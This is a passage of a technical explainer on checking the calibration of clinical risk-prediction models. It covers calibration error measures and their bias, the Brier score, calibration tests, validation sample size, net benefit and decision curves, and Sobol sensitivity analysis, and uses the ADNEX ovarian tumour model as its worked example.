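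The estimated calibration index squares the gaps, which gives large errors disproportionate weight. Its denominator, the sum of the squared distances between the estimates and the overall proportion, makes the value harder to interpret, because the same gaps give a higher index when the estimates lie closer together. ADNEX's index of 0.105 means that the squared gaps add up to about a tenth of that sum.

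### How groups and sample size change the answer

ECE depends heavily on the number of groups. In the three-group example, with estimates of 20%, 50% and 80% and observed proportions of 25%, 40% and 85%, the absolute errors are 5, 10 and 5 points, so ECE is 0.067. Merging the lower two groups gives an average estimate of 35% and an observed proportion of 32.5%, and ECE falls to 0.033. With all patients in one group, ECE is zero. Splitting a group can never lower ECE, because errors that cancelled out within the group now count separately.

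Some of those errors are real and some are noise. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives everyone an estimate close to 20%. The observed proportion in a group of m patients still varies by chance, with standard error σ = √(0.2 × 0.8/m). The average absolute size of a normally distributed error with mean zero is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected ECE of this flawless model is therefore:

| Patients | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
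|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 1,600 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 6,400 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

Either quadrupling the sample size or using a quarter as many groups halves the spurious error. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each. The true model, which used every patient's correct probability, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033, close to the 0.034 that the approximation gives for ten groups.

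The ADNEX data show how much the choice of groups can change ECE. With one group, ECE is the difference between the average estimate and the overall proportion. With 894 groups of one woman each, it is the average absolute difference between estimate and outcome, a measure that Van Calster and colleagues also report.

| | 1 group | 10 groups | 894 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNEX | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.243 |
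| Recalibrated ADNEX | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.237 |

Nobody would use 894 groups, but somebody who did would find almost no benefit from recalibration.

Smoothing doesn't remove the bias, as Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, explain. Let e be the true calibration error at some point of the curve, ê its estimate, and σ the standard error. If ê is normally distributed around e, its average absolute value is

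E|ê| = σ√(2/π) × exp(−e²/2σ²) + e[2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bias is largest when e is zero and disappears when e is several standard errors from zero. They call it "folding", since taking absolute values folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half. In their illustration, a true error of 0.010 has an expected absolute estimate of 0.025, while a true error of 0.045 has one of 0.047.

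They measured the effect with data on 40,830 heart-attack patients. They developed one model on 8,830 patients and another on 500, then computed the ICI of each on validation samples of increasing size. The table gives averages over 100 repetitions, in percentage points.

| Validation patients | Good model, raw | Good model, corrected | Poor model, raw | Poor model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
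| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The good model's raw ICI was three times as high on 500 patients as on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have scored 1.20 on average on 500 patients. A researcher who tested the good model on 500 patients and the poor one on 32,000 would find them almost equally miscalibrated.

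The corrected columns use global inversion, which shrinks the whole error curve by one factor, chosen so that the shrunken errors plus folding would produce the observed ICI. It returns zero if the observed ICI is no higher than noise alone would produce. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models and loess curves, it removed 66% of the bias. The average ICI of those models before correction also depended on the smoother, and was 0.0245 with loess, 0.0230 with splines and 0.0184 with generalized additive models. When models were truly miscalibrated, global inversion sometimes overcorrected, and the typical error of the estimate could be slightly larger than without correction.

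Bootstrap confidence intervals are also biased upward. Resampling adds more chance variation, and taking absolute values turns that variation into apparent error. The recalibrated ADNEX model has an ECE of 0.017, but its 95% interval runs from 0.019 to 0.050 and so excludes the estimate. The interval for a raw ECE or ICI also can't include zero, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

The bias matters most when comparing patient groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues mention a study whose smallest racial or ethnic group was less than a tenth the size of the largest. If the model were equally well calibrated in both groups, noise alone would make the smaller group's calibration error look at least three times as large. A hospital could wrongly conclude that the model was unfair, or dismiss a real problem as noise.

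### The Brier score and its two parts

The Brier score uses each patient's outcome directly and needs no groups or smoother. Researchers can split it in two, with C again standing for the proportion with the outcome among patients who share an estimate:

E(p − Y)² = E(p − C)² + E[C(1 − C)]

The first term is the calibration loss. The second, called refinement, is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss. It is small when the estimates separate patients into groups with risks near 0 or 1. In the three-group example, the calibration loss is (0.05² + 0.10² + 0.05²)/3 = 0.005 and the refinement is 0.185, which add up to a Brier score of 0.19.

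Recalibrating ADNEX lowered its Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118. Logistic recalibration changes the estimates, but women who shared an estimate before still share one afterwards, so the refinement term stays the same and the entire 0.015 drop is calibration loss. Miscalibration large enough to give a 10% estimate to women whose risk was 20% therefore made up only about a ninth of the original score.

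The Brier score is a poor measure of calibration alone. A model that gives all 894 women an estimate of 49% is better calibrated than ADNEX but has a worse Brier score, 0.250. The score also depends on how common the outcome is. Giving everyone the average risk ȳ yields a score of ȳ(1 − ȳ), which is 0.25 when half of patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. The scaled Brier score, which is a model's proportional improvement over that baseline, was 0.47 for ADNEX and 0.53 after recalibration.

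### A curve or a single number

Van Calster and colleagues wrote their guidance for STRATOS, an international initiative that advises researchers on statistical methods. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), assesses 32 measures: three of discrimination, six of calibration, nine of overall performance, eleven of classification and three of clinical utility.

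They set two conditions for a measure. It should be proper, meaning that no wrong model can be expected to score better than the correct probabilities. It should also either describe only statistical performance or take full account of the harms of wrong decisions. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, fourteen meet one, and the F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

Classification accuracy is an improper measure. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX classified 79% of the women correctly before recalibration and 69% after. The published figures imply that recalibration moved 118 more women above the threshold, 13 with cancer and 105 without. Accuracy fell because this added 13 correct classifications and 105 incorrect ones. But a 10% threshold implies that surgeons would accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer, or 117 for 13 cancers.

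The review recommends that every study report the AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the estimated risks of patients with and without the outcome. It describes the calibration plot as "by far the most insightful approach to assess calibration" and recommends confidence intervals around it. It classes ECE, ICI and ECI as neither inadvisable nor essential, because they conceal the nature and direction of the error.

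Machine-learning researchers often prefer a single number such as ECE for practical reasons. A team comparing hundreds of versions of a model can't inspect hundreds of plots, and software can't choose between versions without a number to minimise. Two people may also judge the same plot differently. Health researchers Sadatsafavi and colleagues similarly argue that one number makes comparisons between models or subgroups more objective.

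ECE is risky to optimise by itself. A model that gave all 894 women a risk of 49% would have an ECE of practically zero, so a team that minimised ECE would choose this useless model over ADNEX. The STRATOS review lists ECE, ICI and ECI as strictly proper, which would mean that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. That seems too generous, because in a large sample any moderately calibrated model has an ECE close to zero, even if it ignores most of what is known about the patients. The Brier score is safer for choosing between models because it also reflects how well a model separates patients by risk, and Van Calster and colleagues agree that overall measures of this kind are more convenient for comparisons.

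The STRATOS advice is more convincing for a hospital deciding whether to use a model. The hospital has only one or a few models, so it can inspect the curves, and it needs to know how well each model is calibrated near its decision threshold. ICI is still a reasonable addition if researchers correct it for bias and report the smoother and sample size. They should compare models on the same patients.

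### Tests of calibration

A statistical test addresses a narrower question, which is whether chance alone could explain the observed departure from the diagonal. The traditional choice is the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Researchers form ten groups by estimated risk, count the observed outcomes O and the expected outcomes E in each group of n patients, and add up

(O − E)² / [E(1 − E/n)]

across the groups. On new patients, the sum for a calibrated model approximately follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom, and a value above 18.3 is significant at the 5% level.

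This test fell from favour because its result depends on the arbitrary number of groups and strongly on sample size, and because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the error. Suppose a model gives everyone an estimate close to 20%. If the true risk is 21%, a difference that would rarely matter to a doctor, a study of 100,000 patients will almost certainly reject the model, because the expected test statistic is over 70. If the true risk is 25%, a study of 100 patients will usually not reject it, and may then report good calibration. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated and criticise calibration tests in general for their dependence on sample size.

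The GiViTI calibration belt, which comes from an Italian network of intensive care units, combines a test with a plot. Its developers extended the logistic recalibration model with higher powers of L:

log( o / (1 − o) ) = a + b₁L + b₂L² + …

The software adds a power only if it improves the fit significantly. It then draws a belt containing all the curves that the data don't reject at the 95% level. Unlike a pointwise band, this belt applies to the curve as a whole. In any range of predictions where the belt lies entirely above the diagonal, the model underestimates risk. The accompanying test compares the fitted curve with the diagonal and accounts for the number of powers being chosen from the data.

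*Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Ebrahim, 2026) compares about 30 tests and finds the GiViTI test among the most powerful, without too many false positives. Many of the tests failed to give valid conclusions on a real dataset about low birth weight, and Ebrahim recommends using several tests together with a calibration plot. But the study is mainly about whether a logistic regression has the right formula. Sadatsafavi and Petkau consider this a fundamentally different question from moderate calibration, since a model that omits an interaction can still be moderately calibrated.

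Their own method, the bridge test, requires no groups, smoother or polynomial. Researchers sort the patients by estimated risk and keep a running total of the errors Y − p. After i patients, the scaled total is

Sᵢ = (sum of the first i errors) / √T, where T is the sum of p(1 − p) over all n patients

If the model is calibrated, the total behaves like a random walk. Its final value, Sₙ, should then follow a standard normal distribution, which gives a test of mean calibration. To test the rest of the path, the researchers subtract the overall drift, tᵢSₙ, where tᵢ is the share of T accumulated so far. The resulting path starts and ends at zero and is called a Brownian bridge. Its largest distance from zero has a known distribution under calibration, which gives a second test. The two tests are independent in large samples, so Fisher's method can combine their p-values into one.

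In the three-group pattern with 1,000 patients per group, the errors add up to +50, −100 and +50, and T is 570. Ignoring chance variation within the groups, the scaled total rises to 50/√570 = 2.1, falls to −2.1 and returns to zero. The final value therefore gives a p-value of 1, as would a test of the intercept and slope. But the largest distance gives a p-value of 0.0003, and the combined p-value is about 0.003. For ADNEX, the final value alone would be decisive, because it is about eight standard deviations above zero based on the published averages.

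In Sadatsafavi and Petkau's simulations, the bridge test was nearly always more powerful than an earlier test based on the same running total. The earlier test could do better when the only error was in the overall level, which the bridge part doesn't measure. In one set of simulations, where an intercept and slope could describe every error, the test of intercept and slope did best, as expected. The false-alarm rate was acceptable once T reached about 30, which corresponded to between 40 and 72 outcomes. This is the minimum for a valid p-value, but detecting moderate miscalibration can take many more patients. In a very large sample, even a trivial error can give a significant result, so the bridge test doesn't replace the calibration curve.

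### How many patients a validation needs

Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) showed in *External validation of clinical prediction models* that validating a model on 100 or even 200 patients with the outcome, and as many without, can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. Researchers had relied for years on a rule of thumb from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), who tested six published models on samples of different sizes in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* and recommended at least 100 patients with the outcome, ideally 200 or more.

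A calibration curve needs more patients than the O:E ratio because it must be precise at every level of risk, as a rough calculation shows. For an outcome that affects 5% of patients, the standard error of the logarithm of the O:E ratio is about √(0.95/(0.05n)). A 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 1.25 around a ratio of 1 therefore requires about 1,470 patients, of whom 73 have the outcome. For the curve, estimating an observed proportion of 20% to within five percentage points takes about 246 patients with similar estimated risks, so ten such groups would take nearly 2,500. By this standard, the 894 women in the ADNEX study are enough to establish that the estimates were too low overall, but not to measure the error precisely at each level of risk.

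The current advice is to calculate the sample size of a validation study for each model and setting. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (2024), Riley, Snell and colleagues warned that many validation studies are too small to give reliable answers and advised against rules of thumb. Researchers planning a study first need to anticipate how the estimated risks will be distributed in the new patients, for example from the development data or a pilot study. They then simulate studies of different sizes and choose a size that gives acceptably narrow confidence intervals for each measure. For a model that diagnoses deep vein thrombosis, Snell and colleagues calculated that 2,430 patients were needed, including 531 with a thrombosis. Comparing the calibration of two models often requires more data.

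A smaller study may be enough if the only goal is to decide whether to use the model. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) calculates how much a larger sample would be expected to improve that decision, measured by net benefit. For a model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19, this approach required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration measures precisely. A hospital can be fairly sure that a model does more good than harm before it knows whether an estimate of 12% should have been 10% or 15%, but a doctor who wants to quote that estimate to a patient has reason to insist on the larger study.

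### Several outcomes, counts and survival times

ADNEX estimates separate probabilities that a tumour is benign, borderline, early invasive, advanced invasive or metastatic. The analysis of the 894 women combined the last four types as malignant. To check the full model, researchers can draw a separate calibration curve for each type, since a model can be right about the overall risk of cancer and still confuse early tumours with advanced ones. For counts, such as the number of hospital visits, De Cock Campo replaces the observed proportion with the observed average and defines an intercept and slope in the same way.

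Calibration checks for survival models must account for censoring. If a patient leaves a study after two years, nobody knows whether the outcome occurred within five. Excluding such patients would distort the observed risk, so researchers choose a time point, such as five years, and estimate the proportion with the outcome by then, using a survival method that includes each patient until follow-up ends. They can do this within groups or with a smoothed curve, then compute ICI or E90 as before. Deaths from other causes must be handled separately. Researchers who treat them as ordinary censoring in effect assume that the dead could still have the outcome later. This makes the observed risk too high, so a well-calibrated model would appear to underestimate risk.

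## How miscalibration changes clinical decisions

In a test on 894 women, estimates from the ovarian tumour model ADNEX were off by about nine percentage points on average. An error of that size can cause serious harm or none, depending on which patients end up on the wrong side of the decision threshold and how much worse off they are as a result.

### Deriving the threshold from the harms

The usual derivation is Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain and extend in *The threshold model revisited*. It assigns a utility, a number for how good the result is, to each of four situations:

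| | Patient has the disease | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | U₁ | U₂ |
| Not treated | U₃ | U₄ |

The benefit B in the earlier calculation for ADNEX is U₁ − U₃, which is also what a patient with the disease loses if the doctor doesn't treat (the harm of a false negative). The harm H is U₄ − U₂, which is what a patient without the disease loses through treatment (the harm of a false positive). Solving pB = (1 − p)H for p gives the threshold:

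t = H/(B + H), or equivalently t/(1 − t) = H/B

At the usual 10% threshold for ADNEX, this ratio is 1/9.

A more effective treatment lowers the risk threshold above which treatment is worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a hypothetical drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect. For a patient with a 10% risk, the reduction is 1 percentage point, which equals the harm, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%.

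Djulbegovic and colleagues give a general formula for such cases, where the treatment is meant to prevent the event that the model predicts. The threshold is the risk of harm from treatment divided by the relative risk reduction, multiplied by how much the patient minds that harm relative to the event. Someone who minds the side effect twice as much as the heart attack would therefore take the first drug only if their risk was at least 20%.

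### Net benefit and decision curves

Suppose doctors treat every patient at or above the threshold in a group of n. Compared with treating nobody, each true positive (TP) gains B and each false positive (FP) loses H. Dividing the total by n and by B gives the net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient. A model has to beat two reference strategies, treating no one and treating everyone. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. Treating everyone has a net benefit of (π − t)/(1 − t), where π is the proportion of patients with the disease and t is the threshold, so it is better than treating no one when t is below π and worse when t is above π.

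At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without. Treating all 894 women would mean advanced surgery for 434 with cancer and 460 without.

ADNEX: 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Treat all: 434/894 − (460/894)/9 = 0.485 − 0.057 = 0.428

The difference of 0.014 is equivalent to treating about 1.4 more cancers per 100 women, with no extra unnecessary operations. Multiplying it by nine converts it to 13 fewer unnecessary operations per 100 women, with no extra missed cancers. Vickers and colleagues recommend the second form when the usual practice is to treat everyone.

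Compared with operating on everyone, following ADNEX would spare 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but miss 20 cancers. If missing one cancer is as bad as nine unnecessary operations, those 20 cancers offset 180 of the operations avoided. The net benefit is then equivalent to avoiding 116 unnecessary operations, or 13 per 100 women, without missing any cancers. A surgeon who thought missing a cancer was as bad as 20 unnecessary operations would prefer operating on everyone to using ADNEX at this threshold, and should consider a lower one.

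People weigh the harms differently, so Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in 2006. It plots a model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, alongside the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both strategies across the range clinicians had proposed, from 5% to 40%.

Statisticians disagree about whether decision curves need confidence intervals. Vickers and colleagues argue that a rational decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected utility, whether or not its advantage is statistically significant. In *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, Hoessly (2026) recommends showing the uncertainty because observed net benefit varies by chance. An interval can at least help a hospital decide whether to collect more data before it chooses.

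### Errors near the threshold and far from it

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 400 have a real risk of 5%, 400 a risk of 20% and 200 a risk of 50%. The table compares three models for these patients at two thresholds.

| Strategy | Estimates for the three groups | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | 5%, 20%, 50% | 0.133 | 0 |
| Middle group too low | 5%, 8%, 50% | 0.089 | 0 |
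| Top group too high | 5%, 20%, 90% | 0.133 | −0.050 |
| Treat all | – | 0.111 | −1.000 |
| Treat none | – | 0 | 0 |

At the 10% threshold, underestimating the middle group's risk by 12 points makes using the model worse than treating everyone. Overestimating the top group's risk by 40 points does not change any decisions, because the doctor would treat those patients anyway. At a 60% threshold, the same error leads the doctor to treat 200 patients who should not be treated, and using the model is worse than treating no one.

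*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for this loss. If patients with estimate p have an observed risk c on the opposite side of the threshold t, the loss in net benefit is |c − t|/(1 − t) per patient. Otherwise it is zero. In the example, the loss for the middle group is 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.044.

A model can still be useful despite some of this loss. Hoessly shows that it beats treating no one exactly when the observed risk among patients at or above the threshold is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everyone exactly when the observed risk among patients below the threshold is lower than the threshold. At a 10% threshold, 72% of the women ADNEX flagged had cancer, as did 6.3% of the others, so it met both conditions despite underestimating risk.

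Recalibrating ADNEX on the same women raised its net benefit only from 0.443 to 0.444. The 118 women whom recalibration moved above the threshold had an observed risk of 11%, so neither choice of operation was much better for them. Large errors elsewhere on the calibration curve did not affect decisions at this threshold.

### The simulations of Van Calster and Vickers

In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) studied how often miscalibration makes a model harmful, meaning worse than one of the reference strategies. They simulated 500,000 patients for each setting, with outcome rates of 1%, 20% or 70%. They used a single normally distributed predictor with a higher mean in patients who had the outcome, and varied the difference in means to produce AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They calculated each patient's true risk, then distorted it to produce estimates that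 were too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate, without changing how the patients ranked.

Miscalibration always reduced net benefit, but it made models harmful only in certain cases:

| Error in the estimates | Where the model could be harmful |
|---|---|
| Too low | Worse than treating everyone, at thresholds below the outcome rate |
| Too high | Worse than treating no one, at thresholds above the outcome rate |
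| Too extreme (overfitted) | Both |
| Too moderate | Nowhere |

The paper presents its results as curves, but the study design allows them to be calculated exactly. The next table gives the exact results for an outcome rate of 20% and an AUROC of 0.76, when the log-odds of the estimates are all 1 too low or all 1 too high.

| Threshold | Correct risks | Too low | Too high | Treat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
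| 10% | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| 20% | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.026 | 0.010 | −0.029 | −0.333 |

The model that underestimates risk is worse than treating everyone at a threshold of 10%, and the model that overestimates risk is worse than treating no one at 40%. Better discrimination offsets some of the harm from miscalibration. With an AUROC of 0.86, the model that underestimates risk would have a net benefit of 0.130 at the 10% threshold and would still be worth using.

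Van Calster and Vickers also concluded that net benefit is less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold is close to the outcome rate. This makes sense for overfitted models, because their calibration curves cross the diagonal near the outcome rate, and the estimates are correct at the crossing. It is less clear whether this holds when all the estimates are shifted in one direction. In the table, low estimates reduce net benefit by 0.028 at the 20% threshold and by 0.023 at 10%. The model remains useful at 20% mainly because its advantage over the reference strategies is largest there.

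One real example is a model for men who have had chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer. It estimates the probability that the remaining lymph nodes contain only benign tissue, in which case removing them brings no benefit. The model was developed on 150 patients in Norway and tested on 315 in Indiana. The AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77, and the calibration slope was only 0.53. Using the model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%. The upper range is probably the relevant one, since a surgeon would want to be fairly sure that the tissue was benign before leaving it in place. Recalibrating the model on the same patients removed the harm.

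Van Calster and Vickers also cite the British study of NICE Framingham, the model that selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2-2011 did. Using NICE Framingham was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher, and the traditional treatment threshold was 20%.

### Does calibration matter apart from decisions?

One view is that clinical utility should decide whether to use a model, and that calibration matters only because it affects utility. Vickers and colleagues would recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the range of reasonable preferences. *Decision curve analysis* illustrates the appeal of this rule with two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUROC than the PCPT model (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A urologist couldn't tell from those two facts which model to use,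 if either, but could from decision curves, which weigh weaker discrimination and miscalibration by their consequences. According to Van Calster and Vickers, Sunnybrook was harmful at some thresholds below the cancer rate of 41%, and PCPT was harmful at some thresholds above it.

ADNEX also supports the utility view, because its poor calibration made almost no difference at the usual threshold. Rejecting every miscalibrated model would have meant rejecting ADNEX, even though it was useful to surgeons.

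Others argue that calibration matters in its own right, partly because doctors tell patients their risks. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) give the example of models that predict the chance of a live birth after in vitro fertilisation. A large overestimate would give couples false hope, however well the model ranked them. *In Machine Learning Predictions for Health Care the Confusion Matrix* calls rigorous calibration "ultimately crucial for medical ethics".

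The utility view can often account for how miscalibration affects the couple, because they also have a decision to make, with its own threshold. But it misses errors that mislead them without changing that decision. Suppose a couple's real chance is 40%, the model's estimate is 80%, and they would go ahead at anything above 15%. The error has no effect on net benefit because they would go ahead either way, but it misleads them about something that matters greatly to them, and they may plan their savings and their lives around it.

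Miscalibration is more likely to do harm when people apply different decision thresholds to the same model. If patients with an estimated risk of p have an observed risk of c, any threshold between p and c leads to the wrong decision for those patients. A model that avoids these errors at every possible threshold must therefore be moderately calibrated, meaning that the observed risk among patients with the same estimate equals that estimate. A decision curve that lies above both reference strategies, treating everyone and treating no one, doesn't rule out these errors, because it shows only that using the model is better than not using it.

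The use of models in new settings is a weaker argument for checking calibration. Good calibration in one hospital doesn't guarantee good calibration in the next, but net benefit doesn't transfer reliably either, since it depends on how common the outcome is. In some hospital data, calibration drifted while utility did not. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* found that poor calibration in particular cohorts reduced the models' net benefit but had little effect on the differences between similarly miscalibrated models. Such miscalibration may therefore matter little when choosing between two models, but it still matters when deciding whether to use either. A low net benefit in a new setting could be due to poor ranking or to wrong risk levels, and a calibration curve can show whether recalibration is likely to help.

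### Moving the threshold instead

If ADNEX's estimates are too low, surgeons could act at a lower threshold instead of recalibrating the estimates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that this leads to the same decisions as recalibration when the calibration curve never falls as the estimated risk rises. To act at a 10% risk, surgeons would set the threshold at the estimate whose observed risk is 10%.

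In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest expected cost, counting a missed cancer as nine and an unnecessary operation as one. The best threshold was 6% for the original model and 15% after recalibration, and both gave an expected cost of 0.355 per woman. At a threshold of 10%, the published counts imply expected costs of 0.385 for the original model and 0.371 for the recalibrated one. Re-tuning the threshold therefore appears to reduce expected cost more than recalibration does, but the comparison favours re-tuning because the thresholds were chosen and evaluated on the same women. The best threshold for a perfectly calibrated model would be 10%, so the value of 15% may partly reflect chance.

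Re-tuning the decision threshold requires as much data as recalibrating the model, since both depend on an estimate of the calibration curve. A hospital without local outcome data can do neither. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) explains why choosing a threshold is difficult in this situation. If the size and direction of a predictor's error are unknown, lowering the threshold protects patients whose risk the predictor underestimates but leads to overtreatment of those whose risk it overestimates.

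Average calibration error is a poor guide to whether re-tuning the decision threshold will help. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compared results before and after re-tuning in 540 runs on general machine-learning tasks. Expected calibration error (ECE) was practically unrelated to the improvement, and the neural network, which had by far the largest calibration error, gained the least on average. The study measured improvement by F1 score, which ignores clinical harms, so it can't show how much patients would gain. The result still fits the theory, because an average doesn't show whether the errors lie near the threshold.

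Re-tuning the threshold also corrects only one decision at a time. Surgeons with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 40% would each need a different adjusted value, and a table of those values would amount to a calibration curve. The displayed risk would also remain wrong, so a surgeon could correctly recommend advanced surgery to a woman with an estimate of 7% but would misinform her by quoting that number. Moving the threshold is enough for an alarm that triggers one fixed action and displays no risk. If doctors or patients see the estimate, recalibration is the better use of the same data.

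## The theory of global sensitivity analysis for continuous and discrete inputs

Recalibration applies the same correction to all patients with the same estimate, regardless of which attributes produced that estimate. Sensitivity analysis examines how those attributes affect the estimate. It does not require data on patient outcomes, so a hospital can start on the day it receives the model.

### Changing one attribute at a time

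The simplest approach is to choose a baseline patient, change one attribute, record the new estimate, and restore the attribute before changing the next. An invented model shows what this misses:

risk = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.20B + 0.30AB

A is a continuous attribute such as age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and B is a yes/no attribute such as a serious infection, coded 1 if present. The model's estimate is 5% for a patient with A = 0 and no infection. Raising A alone to 1 adds 10 percentage points, and adding the infection alone adds 20, so an analyst who only made each change separately would expect 35% for an old patient with an infection. The model's estimate for that patient is 65%, and the other 30 points come from an interaction, which appears only when both attributes change.

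The results also depend on the baseline. For an old patient with an infection, removing the infection lowers the estimate by 50 points instead of 20, and reducing A to 0 lowers it by 40 instead of 10.

Changing one attribute at a time from a single baseline covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of attributes grows. With ten yes/no attributes, it covers 11 of 1,024 combinations. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) note in *sensobol* that most studies still use one-at-a-time methods, although interactions are common.

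### Splitting the variance

A global analysis varies all the attributes together, so it needs a probability distribution over patients. Suppose that A is uniform between 0 and 1, that half the patients have B, and that the two are independent. The average estimate is then 27.5%, and the formula is equivalent to

risk = 0.275 + 0.25(A − 0.5) + 0.35(B − 0.5) + 0.30(A − 0.5)(B − 0.5)

The 0.25 is the average effect of A, which is 0.10 in patients without B and 0.40 in patients with it. The 0.35 is the average effect of B, which is 0.20 in patients without A and 0.50 in patients with it. The last term is the interaction.

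The output Y of any model splits in the same way:

Y = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

Here f₀ is the mean of Y, and fᵢ(Xᵢ) is E(Y | Xᵢ) − f₀, the average output at a given value of attribute i minus the overall mean. The term fᵢⱼ is what remains of E(Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ) after subtracting f₀, fᵢ and fⱼ. Every term after f₀ averages zero over each of its own attributes. If the attributes are independent, the product of two different terms therefore also averages zero. Subtracting f₀, squaring both sides and taking the average then leaves no cross-terms:

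Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + …

In the example, A has variance 1/12 and B has variance 1/4.

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.25²/12 = 0.0052 | 0.14 |
| B alone | 0.35²/4 = 0.0306 | 0.81 |
| Interaction | 0.30²/(12 × 4) = 0.0019 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.0377 | 1.00 |

These shares are Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. An attribute's first-order index is its share alone:

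Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

It is the proportion by which the variance would fall, on average, if one learned the attribute's value. The total index adds every interaction that involves the attribute:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all attributes except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

The total indices are 0.19 for A and 0.86 for B. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. A full decomposition for ten attributes has 1,023 terms, so analysts usually compute only the first-order and total indices. Puy and colleagues explain that analysts use the first-order index to rank attributes, while an attribute with a total index of zero can be fixed at any value without changing the output.

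The shares also depend on the scale of the output. For example, a logistic regression might have an intercept of −3 and two independent yes/no attributes, each with a weight of 2 and present in half of patients. On the log-odds scale, each attribute has a share of 0.5 and there is no interaction. On the risk scale, the estimates are 5% with neither attribute, 27% with one and 73% with both, and the interaction accounts for 6% of the variance. A paper that reports an interaction should therefore state the scale.

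### Estimating the indices from model runs

For models with many attributes, analysts estimate the indices by sampling:

1. Draw two tables of N random patients each, with one column per attribute.
2. For each of the d attributes, make a hybrid table by copying the first table and replacing that attribute's column with the one from the second table.
3. Run the model on every row of the d + 2 tables.
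4. To get Tᵢ, take half the average squared difference between the outputs of the first table and hybrid table i, row by row, and divide by Var(Y).
5. To get Sᵢ, do the same with the second table and hybrid table i, and subtract the result from 1.

The method works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution equals its variance. Matching rows of the second table and hybrid table i share only attribute i, so the differences between their outputs measure the variance that remains when only that attribute is known. Matching rows of the first table and hybrid table i differ only in attribute i, so the differences between their outputs measure the variance that remains when every other attribute is known. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020) calls this formula for the total index, which Jansen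 published in 1999, current best practice.

Estimating the indices takes N × (d + 2) model runs, according to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022). With 20 attributes and N = 10,000, that is 220,000 predictions, which require little computation for most clinical models. Engineers with slow simulations often fit a fast approximation, called an emulator, and analyse that instead. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, an emulator built from 1,000 runs of a ten-input model of material strength gave the same indices as another method that used two million runs. A hospital with only slow access to a commercial model might also use an emulator.

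Discrete attributes fit into this scheme because the definitions require only probabilities. *GP+* (2023), a software library, draws random numbers and maps them to categories, while *Mixed-Variable Global Sensitivity Analysis For Knowledge Discovery And Efficient Combinatorial Materials Design* (2023) samples the categories directly. If a model has only a few discrete attributes, enumeration is better because it gives exact indices. For example, five yes/no attributes have 32 combinations, so one can run the model on each and weight the results by frequency.

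Enumeration is also safer for rare attributes. If 1% of patients have B, the two random tables differ on B in only about 2% of rows. With N = 1,000, the estimated total index for B would depend on about 20 pairs of patients.

### Rare dangers can look unimportant

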